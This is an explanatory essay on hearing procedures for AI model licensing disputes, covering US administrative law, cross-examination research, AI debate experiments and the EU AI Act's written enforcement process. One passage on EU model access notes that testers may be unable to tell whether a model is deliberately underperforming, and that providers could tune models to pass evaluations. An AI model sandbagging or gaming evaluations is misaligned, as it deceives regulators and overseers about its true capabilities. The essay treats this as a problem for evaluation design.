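A company applying for an initial licence gets a less formal version of these procedures. The agency may take some or all of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party. It need not separate its prosecuting staff from its deciding staff, and it may issue its own tentative decision instead of waiting for a judge's. Since each new AI model would presumably need a new licence, most disputes under a pre-release licensing law would fall into this category. The full protections would mainly help developers whose models were already licensed.

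A formal adjudication therefore need not be oral. Jordan argued that agencies can run formal adjudications largely in writing, and that lawyers overlook this because they picture a trial. In his view, the most important provisions are the impartial judge, the separation of staff and the ban on private contacts, and cross-examination matters less. This view is persuasive for disputes over measurement, where the useful evidence is usually a log or a new experiment, but less so for disputes about what someone knew.

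A more serious obstacle for developers is that section 554 exempts "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The Department of Justice's examples include grading grain, inspecting locomotives and examining pilots. A skilled inspector who has tested the grain knows its grade better than a judge would, so a hearing would only delay the result. The department also read "solely" to include decisions that rest mainly on a test. The exemption applies even if another statute expressly requires a hearing on the record.

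A regulator could argue that a capability evaluation is a test of this kind. The argument would be strongest under a law with a fixed threshold and a detailed, official test method, because little would remain to decide except the score. It would be much weaker in a dispute like the one over Fable 5. Unlike grain inspectors, who agree on how to grade grain, Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the jailbreak had shown and which other models to use for comparison. A decision that also weighs benefits to defenders does not rest solely on a test, even if those words are read loosely.

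### What a statute means by "hearing"

The formal sections apply when a statute requires an agency to decide a case "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Many statutes require only a "hearing" or a "public hearing", and courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether that wording also triggers the formal sections.

The ruling most favorable to people who want a hearing is the First Circuit's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978). A utility wanted to build a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, that would return seawater to the ocean 39°F hotter than it went in. After a hearing before an administrative law judge, the regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused a permit. The utility appealed to the EPA's Administrator, who asked six agency scientists to review the case and reversed the decision on their advice.

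The Clean Water Act provided for a "public hearing" but did not mention a record. The court presumed that when Congress requires a hearing in an adjudication, it wants a formal one unless the statute indicates otherwise. It reasoned that without a closed record, an agency could decide a case on evidence that a reviewing court would never see.

The Administrator had therefore broken the law. The six scientists acknowledged that the record contained little about how local sea life tolerated temperature changes, then filled the gap from the scientific literature. The court held that they could supply such information as witnesses, "but not as deciders". Under the same rule, an AI regulator's in-house testers could not rerun a test after the hearing and tell the head of the agency that the developer was wrong. They could present such evidence at the hearing, where the developer could respond.

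The court also refused to let the EPA take part of its evidence only in writing, even though this was an initial licence, because a chance to submit documents is not a public hearing. It thought a hearing was especially useful where experts interpret undisputed data, since their credibility is then at stake. It did not order cross-examination, but told the Administrator to consider whether it would help and to hold a hearing if it would.

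Kenneth Culp Davis, who had devised the distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts, called the decision an "atrocious result". He argued that the effect of hot water on marine life was a legislative fact, which a trial is the wrong way to settle, and that the Administrator could have taken official notice of it. In 1983 another appeals court adopted the opposite presumption in City of West Chicago v. NRC, requiring a clear sign that Congress wanted a formal hearing.

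The next year the Supreme Court decided Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule to hearings in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1989, Environmental Law Reporter). The EPA used formal hearings when it fined companies for breaking hazardous-waste rules or suspended their authority to operate. It had created a simpler procedure for orders to investigate or clean up a leak. An agency lawyer with no earlier role in the case presided, the company could speak and submit documents, and nobody could cross-examine. For larger clean-ups, a company could ask permission to send the EPA up to 25 written questions.

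The statute required a "public hearing" for both kinds of order. The court found the term ambiguous, dropped the presumption in favour of formality, and accepted the EPA's reading as reasonable. The EPA had argued that disputes over clean-ups are mostly technical, so a witness's demeanour under questioning seldom matters. The First Circuit had taken nearly the opposite view of expert witnesses.

In *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006), the First Circuit abandoned its presumption that an unclear statute required a formal hearing. The EPA had abolished formal hearings for water permits in 2000, and a Massachusetts power station that had lost its exemption for discharging hot water wanted one. The court held that under *Chevron* the agency's reasonable reading of the statute prevailed. Jordan objected that *Chevron* gave agencies deference because of their expertise, and an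 agency has no special expertise in whether it needs an impartial judge. He compared this deference to letting a team referee its own game. He was not a neutral observer, since he had won the D.C. Circuit case whose presumption that court dropped in 1989, but the conflict of interest he described is real.

### Hearings after Loper Bright

The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explained that the Justices rejected the assumption that Congress leaves ambiguities for agencies to fill, so courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. That removes the reasoning behind the 1989 and 2006 decisions. Their results probably survive, because the Court said it was not reopening earlier cases that upheld particular agency actions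 under Chevron. The EPA can most likely keep its informal hearings for clean-ups and water permits.

An AI statute would have no such history, so a court would have to work out the best reading of its hearing clause. There is a decent case that the old presumption gives that reading. In 2006 the First Circuit described its 1978 ruling as what that court "sensibly thought was the best construction", and courts must now look for the best construction. The Justice Department's 1947 manual also took the view that when a statute simply requires a hearing in an adjudication, it implies that the decision must be based on the evidence from that hearing. In Loper Bright the Supreme Court gave extra weight to interpretations from around the time of enactment. A similar Ninth Circuit ruling, Marathon Oil v. EPA (1977), formally remains in effect, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative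 Procedure & Practice*.

However, agencies have held informal "hearings" for decades with the courts' approval. A judge could conclude that Congress knows and accepts this practice if it writes only "hearing" in a 2026 statute, so a developer should not rely on that word alone to guarantee a formal hearing.

A court would probably treat the FRONTIER Act's hearing on a suspension as informal. The bill's low burden of proof and 30-day deadline would make little sense if Congress expected the APA's formal rules to apply.

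### What the Constitution adds

A developer without a statutory right to a formal hearing can still argue that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires more procedure. Courts apply the test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before holding a full hearing. They weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, along with the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. The EPA considered the same factors before it abolished its water-permit hearings.

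An AI developer's private interest is large in financial terms. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of two leading models, and a longer suspension could use up much of a model's commercial life. But courts have given the strongest protection to people who depend on a payment to live, and a large company is not in that position. A developer may also have no protected interest in a licence it has never held, if the law leaves the regulator free to refuse one. Its claim is stronger if the model is already on sale.

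The risk of a mistake is substantial because a score depends heavily on the testers' tools and number of attempts. The value of extra safeguards varies. Handing over the test logs is a small burden on the government and could expose a leaked answer or a scoring error within days. The gain from a full oral hearing is harder to predict. In the 1989 hazardous-waste case, the court found that formal hearings would double the EPA's costs without reducing errors enough to justify the expense, and it allowed an agency lawyer to preside.

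The government would argue that delay is dangerous. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines immediately because the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Courts would probably treat an order against a model that could help attack a power grid the same way. Due process would then most likely require specific notice, access to the unclassified test results, a chance to answer and a prompt decision, but probably not a trial.

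Judges cannot make an agency add procedural steps merely because they think the steps wise. In Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit for demanding more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act requires when the nuclear regulator made a rule about the environmental effects of reactor fuel. Agencies may decide whether to offer more than the legal minimum, except under constitutional constraints or in "extremely compelling circumstances". The Court later applied this rule to adjudication in Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV (1990). A developer could therefore convince a judge that cross-examination would have discredited the government's test and still have no right to it.

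### Fines and the right to a jury

A formal hearing may not be enough when an agency seeks a fine, because the Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in many civil cases. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, however formal, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. The penalties were meant to punish, which courts traditionally do, and the charge resembled ordinary fraud.

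The Court limited this on 4 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes the case. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies, including AT&T ($57 million) and T-Mobile (about $80 million), for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies argued that they were entitled to a jury. By 8 votes to 1, the Court upheld the FCC's procedure because its fines are not binding. A company can pay and appeal, or refuse to pay. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then considers the whole case without deferring to the FCC. In the meantime, no interest accrues on the fine, and the FCC cannot use the non-payment against the company.

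If a regulator fined a developer for hiding a bad test result, the case would be close to Jarkesy, because concealment looks like fraud. Congress could require the regulator to sue in court, or it could copy the FCC's model. The FCC's model also avoids the APA's formal-hearing sections, which exempt matters that a court will later retry from the beginning. However, the Justice Department may decline to sue, which would leave the fine uncollected. Jarkesy may not apply to export-control penalties, because the Court lists foreign commerce among the historic exceptions to the jury right.

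A jury would not hear a challenge to a suspension, because a suspension is not a money penalty. A developer might therefore get a jury trial over a $1 million fine but only a chance to respond in writing to a suspension order that costs it $100 million.

### How courts review technical findings

Courts reviewing a formal adjudication ask whether "substantial evidence" in the record supports the findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if the judge would have decided otherwise. For informal decisions, courts usually ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. The D.C. Circuit has treated the two standards as equally demanding on questions of fact. In practice, they differ because a formal record is closed and includes the opposing party's responses.

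The nuclear fuel rule from Vermont Yankee came back to the Supreme Court in Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment, though nobody had built such a repository. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption and said that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and offset the optimistic assumption with cautious ones elsewhere.

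Courts still owe significant deference to agencies' fact-finding after *Loper Bright*, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). In the worked example, a court would probably uphold either a finding that the model exceeds 20%, based on the regulator's 18 successes, or the opposite finding, based on the developer's 6. The developer's best chance to correct the result is therefore at the agency.

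Even when courts defer to an agency, it must explain its choices and respond to important objections, so a regulator that ignored good evidence of contamination would probably lose. The agency's claim to expertise must also be credible, so a court might defer less to a Secretary of Commerce who overruled the government's own testers than to one who followed them.

### Choices for an AI statute

Congress can avoid most of the uncertainty by stating in the statute whether the agency must use formal adjudication. The table shows which procedures a few common wordings would probably require for an order against one developer.

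| Wording in the statute | What the developer would probably get |
|---|---|
| "On the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" | The APA's formal procedure, unless an exemption applies |
| "After opportunity for a hearing" | Whatever a court decides the phrase means |
| A hearing "under procedures the Secretary sets by rule" | The Secretary's procedure, as long as it satisfies due process |
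| A list of specific rights, such as access to logs and an independent judge | Those rights, but no others unless due process requires them |
| No mention of a hearing | An informal decision with reasons, and whatever due process requires |

The third wording still gives an agency wide freedom after *Loper Bright*. *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), from the environmental law centre CAELP, explains that Congress can still expressly delegate discretion. The fourth wording suits AI evaluations best, because Congress could require the regulator to hand over the logs and let an independent judge decide whether the testers must answer questions in person.

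Even with the first wording, section 554 exempts "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions" as well as tests. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, review models before release, so the government could invoke the military exemption too. Congress would have to override both exemptions expressly to give developers formal hearings.

It could also have the regulator set the testing method by rule, which would keep that question out of individual hearings. In Baltimore Gas, the Court approved the Commission's decision to settle a general question once, by rule, and apply the answer in every licensing case. But AI test methods go out of date quickly, and a regulator that has to repeat a rulemaking every few months may prefer to argue about its methods case by case.

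## Whether cross-examination exposes errors in technical evidence

If a statute let an independent judge decide whether testers had to answer questions in person, the judge would need to know when such questioning is likely to help. Evidence on this comes from people who have run technical hearings and from laboratory experiments. None of it involves disputes over AI evaluations, so it applies to them only indirectly.

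The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argued with its own judges about cross-examination in 2000. In January its general counsel, Karen Cyr, proposed in *Proposed Rule Revising 10 CFR Part 2* (2000) that the presiding officer question the witnesses in most hearings. The parties could suggest questions in writing, but could cross-examine only if the presiding officer found that the record would otherwise be inadequate. The NRC's licensing judges, who would have run these hearings, objected within three weeks. Their chief, G. Paul Bollwerk, gave the commissioners their reasons in *ASLBP Comments on SECY-00-0017* (2000).

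The judges were defending a procedure they knew well, and their account of its benefits describes no case in which cross-examination changed the result. But they had years of experience with expert witnesses, and they explained how they thought the questioning worked in enough detail for readers to check each step.

### What has to be true for cross-examination to help

In a variation on the worked example, the regulator's report states that its testers ran 60 trials with the prompt in the published test plan and recorded 18 successes. But after trial 30, one tester had added a line to the prompt telling the model to look for a flaw in the login page. The model succeeded in 4 of the 30 trials before the change (13%) and 14 of the 30 after it (47%). The tester thought she was fixing a badly worded prompt, and the colleague who wrote the report did not know about the change.

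Cross-examination is worthwhile only if experts fairly often overstate their findings or leave things out. Bollwerk gave a reason to expect this. In nuclear hearings, experts filed written testimony in advance, and lawyers often drafted or heavily edited it into what he called a "highly polished piece of advocacy". He thought that witnesses exaggerate less if they know they may have to defend every sentence. If so, cross-examination could improve testimony even when the questions uncover nothing. A tester who expected to face questions about her prompts would probably have listed the change.

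Disclosure might expose the error with less effort than cross-examination, since anyone who compared the prompts for trials 30 and 31 would find the extra line within minutes. But disclosure covers only what people wrote down, so if the tester had first tried the hint in an informal session and kept no log, the developer could learn about it only by asking her.

The opponent also has to know what to ask. Bollwerk argued that expert testimony can look very persuasive until someone who knows the subject asks about its assumptions. He pointed out that parties usually prepare their questions with help from such people. An AI developer's engineers know best how their model reacts to small changes in a prompt. If the testers accessed the model through the developer's servers, the company may also have a copy of every prompt.

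However, an opponent cannot question a point it has no reason to suspect. If the testers ran the model on government computers and released only the total, the opponent would see nothing unusual in 18 successes in 60 trials. An outside group that thinks a test was too lenient is in an even weaker position, because it has neither the logs nor the engineers. Bollwerk noted a similar imbalance in nuclear cases, where companies and the agency's staff already had experts while local opponents had to recruit their own.

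Another assumption is that follow-up questions bring out facts that written answers leave out. Suppose the developer asks in writing which prompt the testers used, and the regulator replies that they used the one in the test plan. This is true of only the first 30 of the 60 trials, though the official who writes the reply may believe it is true of all of them. At a hearing, the developer's lawyer could ask "For all 60?" and get an answer in seconds, whereas a written follow-up might take another few weeks.

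The quick answer might also be wrong, because the tester could not check her logs first. The regulator could instead allow a second round of written questions, which would give most of the same benefit if everyone is honest. Oral follow-up has a clearer advantage with an evasive witness, because she has less time to prepare a careful reply and no lawyer to draft it for her.

Finally, the person deciding the case has to recognise when questioning has exposed an expert's error and understand what follows from it. An admission such as "Yes, I changed the prompt halfway through" is easy to understand, but its importance is harder to judge. If the hint made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 14 successes would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons, so the hint probably helped the model. But a real attacker might also know to try the login page, in which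 case the higher rate is arguably more realistic. If the judge excludes the 30 trials with the hint, the remaining 4 successes in 30 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%, which does not show whether the model exceeds the 20% threshold. Cross-examination can discredit a score, but the testers would have to run more trials to replace it.

A skilled lawyer can also make a harmless change look like tampering. Even if the tester had only corrected a folder name in the prompt, hostile questions about "secret alterations" could leave a bad impression. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* presents an economic model of this problem, in which each party chooses which evidence to disclose and a cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the opponent is hiding something. In the model, cross-examination without appropriate safeguards makes the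 court's decisions worse.

### Letting the judge ask the questions

Cyr's proposal would have kept oral questioning but no longer let the parties conduct it. She had found that the NRC's existing informal procedure, which was mostly written, sometimes produced a huge record full of irrelevant and untested material. She therefore agreed with Bollwerk that someone should question the witnesses, but they disagreed about who should do it.

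Bollwerk expected three problems. Both sides might conclude from the presiding officer's choice of questions that he had already taken a side. He would also have to work outside his own field without the advisers who help a party prepare. Even if he read out a question that an expert had written, he might not know enough to follow up on the answer. In the prompt example, a judge could easily ask whether the testers had changed the prompt, hear that they had made "minor formatting edits", and move on, whereas the developer's engineer would ask to see the edits.

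Bollwerk also saw practical problems. If the parties had to exchange their proposed questions beforehand, a witness could rehearse what he called a "canned" answer. If the parties could not follow up in person, they would have to write a branching list of questions to cover every possible reply, and he thought reading such lists aloud would take longer than letting the lawyers ask. He also thought judges could control the parties' questioning in other ways, for example by requiring each lawyer to give the judge a confidential cross-examination plan in advance.

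Bollwerk's objections were predictions, because as far as he knew, nobody had held an oral hearing under the NRC's existing rules for judge-led questioning. Some of them depended on details that a regulator could change. A presiding officer sitting with a technical judge would be better at following up on answers, and could let the parties suggest further questions after each one. The worry about impartiality is harder to remove, though it matters less in countries where judges routinely question witnesses.

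### Critics of trials on scientific questions

Some officials doubted the value of these hearings from early on. In 1962, a Senate subcommittee suggested that agencies might decide reactor licences better without an administrative "lawsuit" (quoted in the NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process*, 2001). In 1972, the law scholar Roger Cramton, who had chaired a federal body that studies agency procedure, proposed judging hearings on nuclear power plants by their accuracy, their efficiency and how acceptable people found them. Barry Boyer's article in the *Michigan Law Review* that year looked for alternatives to trial-type hearings on complex scientific, economic and social issues.

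The NRC came to a similar view about its own hearings, writing in 2001 that it usually did not need formal procedures to build an adequate record and that they too often made cases long and expensive. The commission was no more neutral than its judges, since its own staff were among the experts lawyers cross-examined. Its complaint about cost is still plausible, and delay could matter more for a short-lived AI model than it did for a reactor.

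Bollwerk answered the scientific objection by calling peer review science's own form of cross-examination. The comparison is only partly convincing, because reviewers write their criticisms, and authors get weeks to reply and can run another experiment if the criticism is good. Peer review is arguably a better model for a written exchange between the two sides' experts than for an hour on the witness stand.

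The case for cross-examination is stronger on Cramton's test of acceptability. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. A 1961 study concluded that the agency had adopted formal hearings partly to defend the objectivity of its licensing. A party that distrusts a regulator may accept a decision more readily if it could test the regulator's case itself. This would have been valuable in the Fable 5 dispute, where people openly questioned the administration's motives.

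At a workshop the NRC held in October 1999, public interest groups wanted cross-examination in every case, while industry representatives generally favoured informal hearings. AI disputes could reverse these positions. A nuclear company in a licensing case was usually defending its own application, but an AI developer would more often be attacking the government's test and would presumably want to question the people who ran it.

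### Experiments with competing experts

In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues found that whether questioning by the parties improves accuracy depends partly on who knows what. Volunteers acted out disputes that turned on a hidden fact, with questioning controlled either by the parties, as in an American trial, or by the judge, as in much of continental Europe. The judge-led version revealed the fact more often when only one party knew anything about it, but the party-led version did better when the other party had a hint about it.

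In the prompt example, the developer's lawyer knows from the logs which trials to ask about, so cross-examination has a good chance of exposing the error. Without the logs, the lawyer would be guessing, and a neutral official with the power to demand documents might find out more. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), a follow-up study, examined what happens under the two systems when the decisive fact never comes out. In such cases the burden of proof decides the outcome.

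Opposing parties also select their evidence. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the most favourable evidence from each side, and an idealised inquisitorial court that averages a neutral sample. Neither system is always better, since the parties have better information but the neutral investigator has no stake in the result.

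Splitting the difference between the results each side chooses to present can give a different answer from averaging all the results. Suppose that five reasonable ways of setting up a test give success rates of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 40%. The average is about 18%, below the 20% threshold. If the developer presents only the 10% result, the regulator presents only the 40% result, and the judge splits the difference, the answer is 25%, above the threshold. Cross-examination might bring out the results in between. But the average isn't necessarily right either, because the 40% result matters most if determined attackers would find the fifth setup.

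In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested whether lay people can learn from experts who contradict each other. They used maths problems instead of court cases so that they would know the right answer. The experiment involved 324 students. Students had a minute to choose between two answers to a problem from an American college entrance test, winning 50 cents if they were right and losing 50 cents if they were wrong. Before they chose, two other students who had seen the correct answer each recommended an answer. One of these "experts" earned money when the others got the problem right, and the other earned money when they got it wrong. The students answering the problem were not told which was which.

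Hearing the two experts' recommendations did little by itself to help the students. They benefited mainly when the experts agreed, which nearly always meant that both were telling the truth. Fining the experts for lying worked much better. A $15 fine raised a student's chance of a correct answer by about 56 percentage points compared with working alone, and a $1 fine by about 51.

In another version, the experts had to give reasons and could reply to each other, with up to three turns each. The expert who profited from mistakes lied every time, yet the students' chance of a correct answer rose by about 44 percentage points, so the reasons must have helped them work out whom to believe. This is good evidence that ordinary people can sometimes see through a false expert if a rival expert can reply. However, the experts wrote their reasons and the students read a transcript, so the result supports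 a written exchange at least as much as an oral one.

The researchers also compared cross-examination with another version of the experiment, in which the experimenter checked the experts' statements and silently replaced false ones with the truth. This shows only how valuable cross-examination would be if it always worked.

Difficulty also limited the benefit. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), the same researchers' reanalysis of their data, found that with rival recommendations, weaker students earned 7 cents a problem and stronger students earned 19. An exchange of reasons closed this gap, but not the gap between easy problems and hard ones, which fewer than half of the students could solve alone. Judging whether a prompt gives a model an unfair hint is probably closer to a hard problem. The experts in these experiments also knew the right answer, while in many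 measurement disputes neither side does.

### Mock jurors and flawed studies

Psychologists have studied expert testimony more directly in simulated trials where an expert relies on research with a known flaw. If cross-examination works, jurors who hear it should give less weight to a flawed study than to a sound one. *Expert Evidence*, on Margaret Kovera's website, summarises her research group's work, and the results are not encouraging. In a 1999 experiment, cross-examination did not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in an expert's methods.

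Opposing experts did not solve the problem either. Experts whom researchers asked to respond to a flawed study did identify its flaws, but jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of expert evidence in general and no better at telling good methods from bad. If a presiding officer in a dispute over an AI evaluation discounted both experts because they disagreed, the officer would lose the benefit of their evidence and decide against whoever carries the burden of proof.

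The law professor Valerie Hans has reviewed research on the kinds of scientific evidence jurors find most challenging, which include research methods, statistics and probabilities. Disputes over elicitation and sample size are largely about these subjects. Her proposals include letting jurors ask questions and giving them tutorials, which address difficulty understanding evidence more than dishonesty.

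Licensing judges are not jurors, and an agency can appoint people who understand statistics. But legal training alone is probably not enough. Kovera-style mock trials can only test lay people, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, an overview written by a researcher in the field, reports that judges and attorneys also evaluate expert evidence poorly. It is slightly more favourable about the safeguards, finding that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws, but only sometimes. Mock trials are also short and often on paper, whereas a real cross-examination might last a day, and a good lawyer would adapt it to the answers.

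### Debates between AI models

The most recent experiments come from research on supervising AI. A person checking the work of an AI system that knows more than they do may miss its errors. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, hoping it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that is right only half the time. The comparison closely resembles the choice between hearing both sides' experts and hearing only the regulator's.

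The first clear success used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters argued by quoting from a story that the judge could not see. Judges answered 84% of questions correctly after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after hearing one person. A single human adviser who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When AI models argued instead, debate made no significant difference, partly because the models of the time were bad at finding useful evidence.

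In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, completed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. They could question the AI models in both formats. Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and stayed about the same with a single adviser.

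The adviser was particularly harmful when it was wrong and the judge was right, because about half of these judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser and 9% of debates. Being able to ask questions evidently did not protect judges very well when nobody on the other side told them what to ask. Sceptical judges also did slightly better after a debate than with one adviser, though that difference could have been chance.

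*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, reports five experiments with 507 people on 10 little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate between two copies of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51% to 49% among those who consulted one copy.

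| Experiment | Who argued | Correct after a debate | Correct after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI models | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI models | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 58% | 49% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the difference between 58% and 49% could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but 58% is not much better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have subject experts check them.

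People who felt more confident after reading the debate were right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Combining several people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% beforehand and 62% afterwards. If this holds for trained judges, panel members may benefit from writing down their own conclusions before they confer.

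Carro and colleagues' results do not yet support letting AI models judge the arguments when a regulator is short of experts. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but it reduced a small open model's accuracy from 72% to 48% and made little difference to most of the others. When three copies of the same model had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell. All of these models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so newer judges may do better, though newer debaters will also be more persuasive.

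The most consistent pattern is that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not. Carro and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which AI judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not reliably beat asking the judge without one. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), in which a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The background section of that paper describes tests on four games in which debate was the most successful way for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, but every method worked less well as the gap between the systems grew.

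### Which disagreements this evidence bears on

The case for cross-examination is strongest in disputes about conduct, where someone knows the answer and may have a reason to withhold it. The experiments with dishonest experts and advisers involve this kind of situation. They suggest that the other side should be able to respond, that it needs the documents first, and that even small penalties for lying help. Disclosure rules can provide the documents, and sworn testimony the penalties, without much questioning. The experiments do not show whether judges can spot liars by watching them answer questions, because the participants mostly read text.

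For disputes about measurement, the evidence favours an exchange between experts over a lawyer's questioning. People can follow a rival expert's reply, including a written one, but they struggle with statistics and research methods however the parties present them. Questioning the testers is worthwhile when the logs are incomplete or the report leaves out a choice somebody made. In other cases, the parties usually need new test runs.

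Comparisons between models need even less questioning, because both sides can check them if they have access to the models. The debate experiments suggest that argument adds little when the decision-maker can see the evidence directly. If the developer of the rival model refuses access, the dispute is again about hidden information, and the regulator's power to demand that information matters more than skill at cross-examination.

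The experiments provide no evidence about how much risk is acceptable, because the researchers scored every participant against a known right answer. Cross-examination can still make an expert admit that her recommendation rests partly on a value judgement. For example, a cross-examiner could ask a tester who calls a 30% success rate "unacceptable" what rate she would accept, and her answer would probably show that someone else should decide.

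## Written procedure under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union handles disputes over general-purpose AI models through a written exchange. These models, such as GPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the models, and Article 101 lets it fine their providers, the companies that put them on the EU market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed steps and is the fullest written procedure for AI evaluations now in force.

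The Act has no 20% threshold like the one in the worked example, but the largest providers set their own limits in safety frameworks. Suppose a provider's framework requires extra protections for any model that succeeds at a certain cyberattack more than 20% of the time. The provider records 6 successes in 60 trials, adds no protections and releases the model. The Commission suspects that the provider's testers did not try hard enough to make the attack succeed.

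### From the access decision to the preliminary findings

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents under Article 91. If the answers do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model, using its own staff or outside experts.

To get access to a model, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline. It can demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it, as well as any access the provider's own employees have. A provider that refuses risks a fine. A Dutch business association objected that providers cannot contest the terms before they have to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). A provider can sue and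 ask the court to suspend the decision, but suing does not by itself suspend the deadline.

Broad access to models should prevent some disputes about measurement. Testers who can only send a model prompts may be unable to tell whether it lacks an ability or is deliberately underperforming. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, Uuk (2026) cited METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an evaluation group, had warned that its setup could not reliably detect such underperformance. Uuk also wanted guaranteed access to models with and without their safeguards. The final text mentions neither version, though employee-level access would presumably cover both.

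The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise a provider could study the tests and adjust its model to pass, but without logs it loses the evidence it would need if, as in the earlier example, a tester added a hint to the prompt after trial 30. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that without logs a company cannot check that officials used their access only for the evaluation. It suggested a logging protocol agreed by both sides, which would also preserve evidence for a later dispute.

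The regulation has no stage at which the provider comments on the test plan or a draft of the results. The AI Office may discuss the provider's own testing with the provider before requesting access, but does not have to. An obvious mistake may therefore go uncorrected until the Commission makes a formal accusation, whereas the audited company could correct it under Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

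In the example, the Commission's testers record 18 successes in 60 trials. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider preliminary findings that it failed to assess and reduce the risk properly.

### The reply and the file

The provider has at least 21 days to reply. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words. Annexes do not count toward this limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in length. The provider could therefore attach the logs of 600 new trials, but its argument that the Commission's tools were unrealistic would have to fit in the 50 pages.

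The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. The regulation does not tie the 21 days to the file's arrival. If the provider's advisers get the file on the third day and take a week to notice the changed prompt, they have 11 days left to run new trials and write up the results, unless the Commission extends the deadline.

The provider gets the documents in the file that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. It also names in advance a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can normally read the whole file without redactions. They must not work for the provider or share what they read with its staff. Anyone in this group who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission.

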